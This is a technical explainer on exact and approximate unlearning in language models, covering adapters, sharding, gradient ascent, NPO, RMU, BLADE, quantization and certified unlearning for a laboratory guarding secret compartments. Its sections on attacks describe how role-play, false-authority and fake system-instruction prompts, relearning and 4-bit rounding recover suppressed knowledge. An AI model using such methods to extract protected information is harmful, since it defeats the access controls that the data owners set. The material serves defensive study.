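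When one document is removed, the system loses everything in that document's slice, and sometimes later slices too, until the next retraining. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the removal exact because no active part of the model was trained on the document. The stricter definition requires the result to match a model retrained without only that document, but it matches a model trained without the whole slice. If the document contains a secret, the laboratory must also erase the switched-off matrices from every copy, since anyone with the file could switch them on again.

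#### Combining adapters for each query

SISA also has to run every query through every shard's model, so with a large language model and four shards, each answer takes about four times as much compute. *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-Based Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with Adapter Partition and Aggregation. This method trains one LoRA adapter per shard and, for each query, averages the adapters' weights into a single temporary adapter, so the model runs only once. Adapters that did well on similar test questions count for more in the average.

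The models predict whether a user will like a film, book or game. With 1,024 training examples in four shards, removing an example from the film data was 3.96 times faster than full retraining, and combining the adapters added about 0.02 seconds per query. On an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, standard SISA lost 0.037 on the film data. The new method lost less, and on one version of the book task it did slightly better than a single adapter trained on everything. Accuracy fell when the shards shrank from 256 examples to 128.

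The claim that this removal is exact is not quite right, because the withdrawn example still affects one shared choice, the grouping of examples into shards. An algorithm groups similar examples using the whole dataset, and the method keeps that grouping after a deletion. Assigning examples to shards at random avoids this, but on the book data it lowered the score from 0.674 to 0.650.

### Exact removal without training any weights

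A laboratory can also adapt a model without changing its weights by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This is called in-context learning. To remove an example, the laboratory stops using it. For the removal to be exact, it must also choose the remaining examples as it would have if the deleted one had never been there.

Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, solve this selection problem with a method called ERASE. It turns each example into a list of numbers, groups the lists into clusters, and puts the example nearest each cluster's centre into the prompt. Normally, any deletion could shift the centres slightly and change the selection. ERASE rounds the centres to points on a grid, so deleting one example rarely changes them. After each deletion, it checks whether the rounded centres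 would have been different without that example, and repeats the clustering only if so. The expected computation per deletion does not grow with the size of the model or the dataset. The final version, *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

With in-context learning, deletion takes almost no computation, but every query takes more because the model has to read the examples each time. On a task about sports, a query took 7.0 billion operations with a fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt. Retraining the fine-tuned model after a deletion took 71 trillion operations on average. The extra 13.7 billion operations per query add up to that amount after about 5,200 queries, so in-context learning takes less computation overall only if the system answers fewer queries than that between deletions.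 With four examples, the break-even point falls to about 2,600 queries.

These figures come from small fine-tuning sets. Retraining on a larger set would take more compute and raise the break-even point. Still, research agents that work all day could quickly exceed several thousand queries, while a partner might withdraw documents once a year. ERASE matched fine-tuning on several of the 15 tasks but not all, and Muresanu and colleagues could not explain the differences.

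A few examples in a prompt can show a model how to do a task, but they can't convey a whole compartment. A search system that puts relevant documents into the prompt can draw on much more text, and the laboratory can delete a document from its index without retraining the model. Fleshman and colleagues point out that the search may miss a relevant document, long prompts slow the model down, and a prompt holds a limited amount of text. Their adapters were trained on an average of more than 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) each.

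### The price in quality and upkeep

#### How much an adapter can hold

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight model. In one experiment, they trained it on up to 20 billion tokens of code and tested it on short programming problems. The fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of them. The model with the best LoRA adapter, which had a high rank of 256, solved 22.4% after all 20 billion tokens, about as many as the fully fine-tuned model had solved after 4 billion. The changes made by full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical LoRA adapters, which may explain part of the gap.

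On a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, with 73 million tokens, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%. Rank 16 reached only 36% after four passes through the data. LoRA did less damage to the model's other abilities. After training on the 20 billion tokens of code, the model averaged 62% on tests of common sense and general science with LoRA and 55% with full fine-tuning.

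Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a more general rule, based on experiments with newer models and ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets when it was applied to all layers with a suitable learning rate. When a dataset was too large for the adapter, learning continued but was less efficient.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score, needs much less capacity. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that one attempt with a right-or-wrong score provides at most about one bit of information. In its example, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide at most about 320,000 bits, while the smallest possible adapter (rank 1) for an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million weights. In its experiments, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

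C's 10,000 documents would contain about 10 million tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. Fleshman and colleagues' rank-64 adapters memorised more text than that almost completely, so capacity is unlikely to be a problem, although recalling documents is easier than using them in research. A compartment containing billions of tokens of code would be harder to fit in an adapter. A higher rank would help, but at rank 256 across all layers of an 8-billion-weight model, the adapter would have about 700 million weights and take up 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the laboratory's current adapter.

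#### Less sharing and more files

Separate training also prevents one compartment's data from improving another's adapter. If C's method would improve A's data cleaning, A's adapter can't learn the method without losing its independence from C. Each adapter also has to learn any background the compartments share but the base model lacks. An agent cleared for both A and C could load both adapters, but combining them can reduce their quality.

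The effect of splitting depends on the system's task. Bourtoule and colleagues tested models on new images, and accuracy fell as the shards became smaller. Fleshman and colleagues tested whether adapters could complete documents from their own training data, and smaller groups usually gave better results, probably because each adapter had more weights per document. Splitting a compartment may therefore do little harm to an agent that looks up past results, but more to one that combines ideas from many projects.

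A system with many adapters also has to choose the right one. The router in AdapterSwap chose correctly for 69% to 81% of documents, depending on the base model. For Mistral, the routing errors raised average perplexity from 1.4 to 1.9. A laboratory that assigns each agent to one compartment doesn't need a router to choose between compartments, but the system still has to choose between adapters if the compartment has one for each project.

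Ten shards with ten checkpoints each would take only 3.4 gigabytes at the size of the laboratory's current adapter. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one server can keep many adapters in memory and answer queries for several at once. Keeping track of the files is the larger burden, because when C closes, the laboratory has to find and delete all 100 checkpoints, each of which contains some of C's knowledge.

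### When nobody drew a boundary in time

All of these methods require the developer to separate the data before training. Without that separation, even a simple removal request can take a lot of computation. In *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), removing one category of images from an ordinary classifier meant retraining the whole model on the remaining categories.

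Bourtoule and colleagues explain that a document affects every training step after it is used, because each step starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced. The developer therefore can't simply subtract the document's influence. A checkpoint from before the document was used lets the developer skip the earlier training, but they still have to redo everything after it.

The work needed to add a boundary late depends on where the data went. If the laboratory had trained one adapter on A, B and C together, it could discard that adapter and train two new ones on A and B. This would be inconvenient, but the base model would stay unchanged. The problem is much worse if early notes on C's method went into the base model's training data before anyone recognised their value. Sharding doesn't help much if the secret appears in documents throughout the compartment, because then nearly every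 shard needs retraining.

To remove the early notes exactly, the laboratory would have to find them all and repeat the base model's training without them, either from the beginning or from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any of them. It would then have to retrain every adapter on the new base. If it doesn't have the resources for this, it can keep the existing model and try approximate unlearning.

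## How approximate unlearning works and what it leaves behind

Suppose that early notes on C's method did end up in the base model's training data, and that the laboratory can't afford to train the base again. It can instead train the existing model a little further, in a way that makes it worse at reproducing the notes. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write the usual goal as minimising a sum of two terms:

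L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain term, weighted by α, is usually the ordinary training error on the retain set. The full retain set of a base model is nearly all of its training data, so developers use a sample. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines texts on subjects close to the forget set with general text from Wikipedia.

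The main methods differ in the forget term. In the formulas below, p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and p₀(y|x) is the same probability before unlearning.

### Four ways to make a model forget

#### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises log p(y|x) for each example. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set, by minimising

L_forget = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set

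A logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing this term by pushing the correct word's probability, p, from one in a million to one in a billion. The gradient on that word's score grows as p falls because it is proportional to 1 − p, which is close to zero while the model predicts the word almost perfectly and close to one after it can no longer predict it.

Gradient ascent can also erase knowledge the model should keep. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) tested it on TOFU, a standard test in which a model must forget invented authors. They used it to remove 20 of 200 authors from a model with 1 billion weights. The model's score on the knowledge it should have kept fell to zero, compared with 0.59 for a retrained reference. Adding the retain term, a combination called gradient difference, brought the score to 0.44.

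Even when approximate unlearning leaves the model usable, it may not remove the targeted knowledge. The training objective covers only the probability of particular answers to particular prompts. Training can lower that probability by changing how the model puts a fact into words without removing the fact itself, so a differently worded prompt may still retrieve it.

#### Negative preference optimisation

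Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, limits the push by comparing each answer's probability with its starting value:

L_forget = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

This term can't fall below zero. If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, the push is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times that of gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0.1. At that value, the push is still 77% as strong as gradient ascent's once an answer has become 100 times less likely, and 18% as strong once it has become 10 billion times less likely. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so reductions of that size are not unusual.

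The tests below include two variants. SimNPO drops the comparison with the starting model, and AltPO also rewards the model for giving plausible alternative answers.

NPO does less damage than gradient ascent, but its unlearning is often fragile. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that NPO ends at a sharp minimum, a point where a small change to the weights raises the error steeply. Such a change, for example from a little further training, can reverse the unlearning.

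#### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. It picks one layer and minimises

average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h(x) is the chosen layer's output for text x, and h₀(x) is its output before unlearning. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c sets its length. Training steers the layer's output towards this meaningless target for texts in the forget set and keeps it close to h₀(x) for other texts.

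The later layers then receive nonsense about the forgotten subject and produce something unrelated. After RMU, one model described a forgotten literary author as an expert on the C# programming language. But the objective depends only on the layers up to the chosen one, so training doesn't change the later layers. According to the same survey, Łucki and colleagues corrected a model's internal representations while it ran after RMU, and its score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge rose back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They changed no weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

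#### Prompt-based suppression

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the model's input. In-context unlearning (ICUL) adds worked examples to the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question the model should no longer answer. Soft prompting for unlearning (SPUL) trains a few extra input vectors that steer the model away from the subject. Filters that block certain questions or answers also leave the weights unchanged.

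All of the knowledge stays in the model, and Wang and colleagues warn that hostile prompts may still reach it. Anyone with the weights can also run the model without the added prompt or filter, so prompt-based suppression is weak access control for a laboratory whose staff can load the base model themselves.

### Six methods and two forgotten authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft compared six of these methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), then attacked the four that had seemed to work. They used TOFU, a dataset of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights, on all 4,000 pairs. They then applied each method to that trained model to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (TOFU's 1%, 5% and 10% splits).

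Forget Quality, TOFU's main score, compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model trained without them. It is the p-value of a statistical test, so a score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. A high score does not show that the two models behave the same, especially on the 1% split, which has only 40 questions.

The attacks used only the 1% split. A second language model wrote prompts for each of the 40 forgotten questions and rewrote those that failed. It used eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, false claims of authority, rewordings and unfinished texts for the unlearned model to complete. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

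| Method | Forget Quality, 1% split | Forget Quality, 5% split | Forget Quality, 10% split | Recovery rate under attack, 1% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL (prompt-based) | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not attacked |
| ICUL (prompt-based) | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not attacked |
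| No unlearning | | | | 87.5% |

The two prompt-based methods failed the ordinary test once there were more than a few authors to forget. The other four did well on it, at least on the 1% split, but attacks recovered almost as much from them as from the model with no unlearning. SimNPO, for example, had a nearly perfect Forget Quality of 0.999 but a recovery rate of 74.7%. Attack prompts written as if from an authority or as system instructions worked best, at about 87% on average, while multiple-choice questions worked worst, at 45% to 70%.

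On its own, translating the questions into seven other languages recovered only 33 of 1,116 answers. This test counted overlapping words instead of using the judge, so its result is not directly comparable with the others.

The gap between Forget Quality and the recovery rates is large, but the study attacked only one model, which had unlearned two authors. One of the researchers checked ten of the judge's decisions without seeing its scores and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. One of these answers gave the occupations of an author's parents as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer, yet scored higher than several correct answers. In the third, the judge missed a correct answer that scored 0.19. The researchers picked the ten cases to cover a range of situations, so the results can't be used to estimate the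 error rate for the other 1,270.

The more serious problem is that Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues did not run their attacks on a retrained reference model, though they used one to calculate Forget Quality. A model that had never seen the writers in the questions would still guess some answers correctly. In the study's main example of a recovery, the SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of a writer named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the surname.

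Results from Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that a retrained model might also have had a substantial recovery rate. They trained a reference model of the same size without the two authors and asked it the same 40 questions in the ordinary way. Its answers scored 0.41 for word overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match, probably in part because the answers repeat words from the questions. The judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.92), and a score of only 0.2 counted as a recovery.

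But guessing can't explain everything. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word answer about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, and the AltPO model named the prize that the other author had won. Some of the knowledge clearly survived, but without the control we can't tell how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% it accounts for. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post on the study from November, reasonably describes the result as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

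### Stronger methods from late 2026

The four methods in that study date from 2024, and newer ones resist prompting much better. BLADE, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues introduced in August 2026, replaces the endless push of gradient ascent with one that stops:

L_forget = average over words of max(0, τ · log V − H)

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next word, which measures how uncertain the model is, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Entropy is highest, at log V, when every word is equally likely. BLADE sets τ to 0.7, so training leaves a word alone once the entropy reaches 70% of that maximum. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this is the same uncertainty as choosing evenly among about 3,800 tokens.

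Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three steps of ordinary training on the retain set to repair earlier damage. It also adjusts the weight of the retain term, raising it quickly whenever the model does too badly on the retain set and lowering it slowly afterwards. BLADE trains only LoRA adapters, which limits how far the model can drift. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the retained-knowledge score on a test with the Harry Potter books fell from 0.66 to 0.31.

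On TOFU's 1% split, two fixed hostile prompts extracted the forgotten answers from the BLADE model 2.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for NPO and 50% for SimNPO. An automated search for text that triggers the answer failed on all 25 questions tried. These attacks were weaker than those in the study by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, and the threshold for success was higher, which is probably why NPO also looks much better here than in that study.

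A method's settings matter as much as the choice of method. SimNPO scored almost perfectly on Forget Quality in one study. In the other, which used default settings to remove the same two authors from the same model, the model still assigned an average probability of 0.92 to the answers it was supposed to forget.

BLADE's success at suppressing answers also makes its model behave less like the retrained reference. A retrained model with 1 billion weights scored 0.41 for word overlap on the forgotten questions, while BLADE scored 0.04 because it often answers with meaningless tokens. Asked who was arrested for the murders in a Harry Potter book, it replied "197". Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider this safer than a plausible wrong answer, and they suggest that developers replace such output with "I don't know". The meaningless output is a drawback for a laboratory with secrets, because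 an outsider who sees it on one kind of question about training methods can tell which subject the laboratory removed.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) tested a method called EASE on the same 40 questions. The attacker put some facts about the forgotten author into the conversation and then asked for others. EASE's answers shared almost no four-word sequences with the originals, scoring 0.005 and 0.007 in two versions of the attack, whereas a single such exchange completely undid SimNPO.

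The choice of objective explains only part of the progress. Choi and colleagues kept the objectives of gradient difference, NPO and RMU but changed how each training step updates the weights. Standard training adjusts every number in a weight matrix separately, while their version treats the matrix as a whole. On TOFU's 5% split with a 1-billion-weight model, this raised NPO's combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness from 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.72 for the retrained reference.

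### Relearning tests

Someone who has the weights can run a relearning test as well as question the model. They train the unlearned model briefly and check whether the removed knowledge comes back unusually fast.

The early results were discouraging. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and then tested them on the others. If the facts are independent, a model can't infer some from the others, so any untrained facts it recovers must still have been in its weights. The models recovered much of the untrained information. The survey reports that Łucki and colleagues restored most of a model's hazardous abilities after RMU with as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. They concluded that unlearning mainly hides knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

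Fine-tuning may restore forgotten answers even when the training material only resembles what was unlearned. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which forgotten answers returned after training on questions that had the same sentence structure but were about different fictional authors. A laboratory could therefore accidentally reverse its own unlearning during ordinary fine-tuning.

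A relearning test also needs a control, because further training may teach a model the style of the questions or make it better at guessing. If the training uses the forgotten documents, it also teaches the answers directly. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives the same training to a retrained reference and counts only the unlearned model's extra recovery as leakage. Its experiments use knowledge-graph embeddings, a simpler kind of model that stores facts as positions in space, but the same comparison works for language models if someone can afford to train the reference.

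The amount of training also matters, because enough of it would teach the documents to any model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) trains every model for only five passes over 50 forgotten documents. The test can therefore rank methods by how easily their effect can be undone, but it does not show how much a more determined attacker would recover.

BLADE does poorly on this kind of test. After one pass of training on the forget set, its overall score on TOFU fell by 69% on average, and the score of its closest rival, PDU, fell by 61%. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran this test only once for each setting. The test trained the models on the forgotten answers themselves, so even a model that had never seen them would have learned some, and the drop overstates how much BLADE had left behind. The researchers still describe relearning as a weakness, and suspect that BLADE changes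 the model just enough to remove the visible traces.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids this problem by including a retrained model in its comparison. The model treated with the paper's method, DareU, relearned the forgotten answers more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know", but not as slowly as the retrained model. The gap suggests that the weights still contained something that helped with relearning. Choi and colleagues also report less recovery in relearning tests when they update whole matrices.

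Other researchers train the model in advance to resist the attack. Some look for weights at which the model stays bad at the forget set even after the small change that would most improve its performance there. This avoids the sharp minimum that makes NPO fragile. Others simulate later fine-tuning during unlearning and penalise any recovery. Both approaches prepare the model for changes of a particular kind and size, so an attacker with more data or time may still succeed.

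### When rounding the weights brings knowledge back

Knowledge sometimes returns without any training. Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a small number of values to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that this can restore knowledge the model had seemed to forget.

Abitante and colleagues explain the cause. With N bits per weight, the allowed values are a distance s apart, where

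s = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.312 to 0.304:

| | Exact weight | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.312 | 0.3125 | 0.3 |
| After unlearning | 0.304 | 0.30625 | 0.3 |

Unlearning usually makes many small changes to a model's weights, because larger ones would damage the rest of the model. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can erase these small changes. If most of them disappear, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original.

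The effect can be large. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) used BBC news articles from MUSE, another standard test. Unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles on average, and about 54% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

Abitante and colleagues propose unlearning with LoRA. An adapter can be trained at a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning allows, so it can make fewer but larger changes that survive rounding. They train the adapter with the usual objectives, merge it into the weights and round the result. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, they combined gradient ascent with a retain term. At 4 bits, the fully fine-tuned model still scored 24 out of 100 on the knowledge it was supposed to forget, while the LoRA version scored 0. The LoRA version also kept more of the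 knowledge it was supposed to keep (50 against 44).

However, almost no knowledge returned in their experiments even without LoRA, so the results don't show that LoRA prevents it from returning. The largest rise in any memory score after rounding to 4 bits was 1.4 points, and most scores fell. On the news articles, several methods had removed so little knowledge that rounding had hardly anything to restore. After one method, the model still scored 57 before rounding, compared with 64 for the original model. LoRA made some kinds of unlearning work better and protected the models' usefulness, but it is still unclear whether it solves the problem that the other studies measured.

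The laboratory's own compartment B poses this danger because it works on running models efficiently. If B's team compresses the base model after the model has passed its unlearning tests, the notes on C's method may come back, so someone has to repeat the tests on the compressed version.

### Adapters that hold the suppression

BLADE and several other recent methods freeze the original weights and store the unlearning in an adapter. That adapter suppresses knowledge that remains in the base model, so deleting it brings the knowledge back. Deleting C's adapter removes knowledge instead, because the laboratory stores each compartment's knowledge in the adapter itself.

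In the earlier toy model, where training means averaging numbers, the base equals 10 if it never saw C's document and 12 if it did.

| | Base | Adapter | With the adapter | After deleting the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's compartment adapter | 10 | +6 | 16 | 10 (C's knowledge gone) |
| Unlearning adapter | 12 | −2 | 10 | 12 (C's knowledge back) |

Wang and colleagues build their adapter from small matrices inserted after some of the model's layers. Each matrix U multiplies the layer's output h and starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. They first work out how to nudge h so that the model becomes more confident of the answer it should forget, then set U to push h in the opposite direction. They restrict the change to directions that texts in the retain set hardly use. Because the edit is stored entirely in U, removing the adapter "restores the original block computation".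 Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this reversibility as an advantage of BLADE, because developers can switch off the adapter to undo a mistake.

An unlearning adapter that leaves the base model unchanged is convenient for a company that wants its chatbot to stop quoting a novel. It is risky for secrets, because anyone who can load the base model without the adapter can get the information it suppresses. An administrator who closes compartment C by deleting every adapter with "C" in its name could accidentally delete the unlearning adapter too, restoring access to the notes.

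Once the unlearning adapter is merged into the base, it can no longer be switched off. The laboratory also has to delete every copy of the old base, which still contains the notes. Merging doesn't improve the unlearning itself. In the toy model, −2 is exactly the right correction, but no one knows the corresponding correction for a real network without retraining it.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to tell suppression from erasure by looking inside the model. They find the internal activity that goes with a subject, block it, and train a LoRA adapter to imitate the blocked model. They then check whether the subject's name still becomes likely in the first steps of an answer, even if the model never says it. By their definition, four of nine models reached "true erasure", three only hid the knowledge, and two sometimes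 still named the subject. But "true erasure" describes the model with its adapter attached, and the frozen weights still contain the subject. If the adapter stays a separate file, removing it would undo the unlearning in all nine models.

### Certified unlearning

Every test so far covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Certified unlearning replaces these tests with a proof that unlearning and retraining produce any given result with nearly the same probability, within a factor of e^ε and a small allowance δ.

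Such a certificate covers more than the model's answers. Prompting, relearning, quantization and any other later processing cannot weaken the bound, as long as they use nothing else that depends on the forget set. If ε and δ are small, no relearning test can succeed much more often than it would on the retrained reference. The bound also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no other kind of approximate unlearning does.

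A method in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows where the proof comes from. It needs a strongly convex error function, which means that the error forms a single bowl and that the bowl curves upwards in every direction by at least some amount λ. After a deletion request, the developer trains the model on the retain set until the slope of the error is no more than Δ. In such a bowl, any two points with slopes that small are at most 2Δ/λ apart, so the unlearned model must be close to a model retrained in the same way. The developer then adds random noise to every weight, with standard deviation

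σ = (2Δ/λ) · √(ln(1/δ)) / ε

which is enough to hide the remaining difference. If Δ is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the two models are at most 0.02 apart. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 0.068.

This argument fails at the first step for large networks. Their error landscape has many valleys instead of one bowl, so there is no suitable λ, and retraining may end in a different valley far from the unlearned model. The survey *SoK* calls this the key barrier to certified unlearning. The noise is also a problem, because hiding a difference of at most 0.02 would require adding noise of 0.068 to each of 8 billion weights, which would move the model a total distance of about 6,000.

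Researchers have extended the proofs in small steps. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks with two layers, while language models have dozens. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) reports that its proof should also work for some landscapes with several valleys, provided that removing the data leaves the model in the same valley. The paper leaves open whether transformers, the kind of network behind language models, meet that condition.

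Certified unlearning methods can also handle only a limited number of deletions within a chosen tolerance. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) calls this limit "deletion capacity". It matters for a compartment because a deletion request may cover thousands of documents that all describe the same secret.

A laboratory can get an unlearning guarantee for a language model if it prepares in advance. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. The laboratory first trains a base model with differential privacy, either by adding noise during training or by randomly replacing revealing phrases in the documents. It keeps this protected model permanently and fine-tunes a copy on the original documents to make it more useful. When a deletion request arrives, it fine-tunes a new copy of the protected model without the documents to be deleted. This takes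 about half the computation of full retraining.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Al Mahmud and colleagues cite differential privacy's inventors, who hold that ε should be at most 1 and that a guarantee with ε above 10 is too weak to be useful. At 10, an outcome can be about 22,000 times as likely as it should be. The guarantee also weakens when a secret appears in several documents. If δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one document becomes kε for k documents, so if a secret appears in 20 notes, each protected at ε = 1, the limit on that ratio rises to e^20, or about 485 million.

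The procedure closely resembles the laboratory's use of adapters, since both keep an earlier model that is safe to return to. But noise only obscures the documents in Al Mahmud and colleagues' base model, while a frozen base that was never trained on C's documents needs no noise and has an ε of zero.

### A base model that learned C's early notes

The laboratory's notes would be harder to unlearn than TOFU's fictional authors, which the model learns about in a final round of fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text forgot fine-tuned knowledge faster than pretrained knowledge. It also proves that fine-tuned knowledge can be removed without harming the rest of the model, since the developer can return to the weights from before fine-tuning. Deleting an adapter does the same thing. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier point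 to return to, and the paper proves, under some assumptions, that forgetting it always makes the model lose something else it knew.

Approximate unlearning could still help if the laboratory controls how people use the model. Most staff and agents only send queries to the base model, and a technique as resistant to prompting as BLADE or EASE would make the notes much harder for them to extract. The laboratory could also add a filter and watch for repeated questions about the method.

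Teams that can load or fine-tune the weights could bring the notes back, on purpose or by accident. The laboratory should therefore keep treating the unlearned base as material from compartment C, allow only people cleared for C to handle the file, and repeat its tests whenever someone fine-tunes or compresses the model. It can lift those restrictions when it trains its next base model on data that excludes the notes.

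## What the shared base model still knows

Deleting C's adapter does not change the base model, which keeps anything it learned from C's early notes. The deletion may also remove less than the laboratory expects, because an adapter only has to learn what the base lacks. In the toy model, a base trained on C's document was 12 instead of 10, so C's adapter would be +4 instead of +6.

### How compartment material reaches the base

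Laboratories eventually update or replace a base model that was clean when a compartment opened, and each time they have to assemble a very large set of training data. Leaving out C's folder is easy, but some of C's material may be outside that folder.

Some files may be mislabeled. One of C's researchers might have saved a table of results in A's folder, or written the first notes on the method before the laboratory opened the compartment.

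Copies are harder to find. An engineer who wants to run C's method on the laboratory's shared computers might copy its settings into the common training code and add a comment explaining why they work. A manager might paste two paragraphs of a memo from C into a planning document. A search for C's file names or codewords could miss both copies. A filter that removes duplicate documents would miss them too, because the rest of each file is different.

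Material can also enter the base after the main training. Suppose the laboratory fine-tunes the base on recent internal code, documents and chats to make it a better in-house assistant. That data comes from every team, and the fine-tuning changes the shared weights. Answers that C's agents wrote can enter the base the same way.

The laboratory could use a classifier, a small model that labels each document, to look for C's material before training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, explain why this is difficult. Labelling a large training set well is expensive, and sensitive passages often appear in otherwise ordinary documents. They cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. If the laboratory discarded everything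 resembling C's method, it would lose much of its ordinary writing on training models, which its research agents need.

### What deletion achieves on a clean base

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested adapter deletion on a base model whose training data they controlled. Their paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), was a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Their models had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. They also trained on four restricted domains of about 40 million tokens each: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a private codebase.

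They compared several ways of giving different users access to different domains. Filtering took the most compute because it meant training five separate models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one domain. These models serve as retrained references. For LoRA, they trained one base on general text, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each domain, as the fictitious laboratory did. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that takes a model trained on everything and makes it as uncertain as possible about the restricted domains, and GRAM, which trains removable parts together with the base.

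#### The compute ratio

Prediction errors, or losses, are hard to compare across subjects, so Roland and colleagues converted them into amounts of training. Their yardstick was a baseline model trained on all the data. They measured its loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fitted a curve

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for that domain. Reading the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline reached any given loss. The compute ratio of another model is then

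(baseline steps needed to reach that model's loss) / (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss)

For example, suppose the baseline finishes after 20,000 steps with a loss of 2.50 on virology, and a model without virology has a loss of 2.70. If the baseline passed 2.70 at step 10,000, the other model's compute ratio is 0.5. Its loss is only 8% higher than the baseline's, but its ratio is half as large because loss falls very slowly late in training. A model that matches the baseline has a ratio of 1, and a model that does better has a ratio above 1.

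The table gives the ratios Roland and colleagues report, averaged over the five configurations. The last column gives the ratios for the removed domains after an attacker fine-tuned the model on half a million tokens from each domain.

| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
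| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
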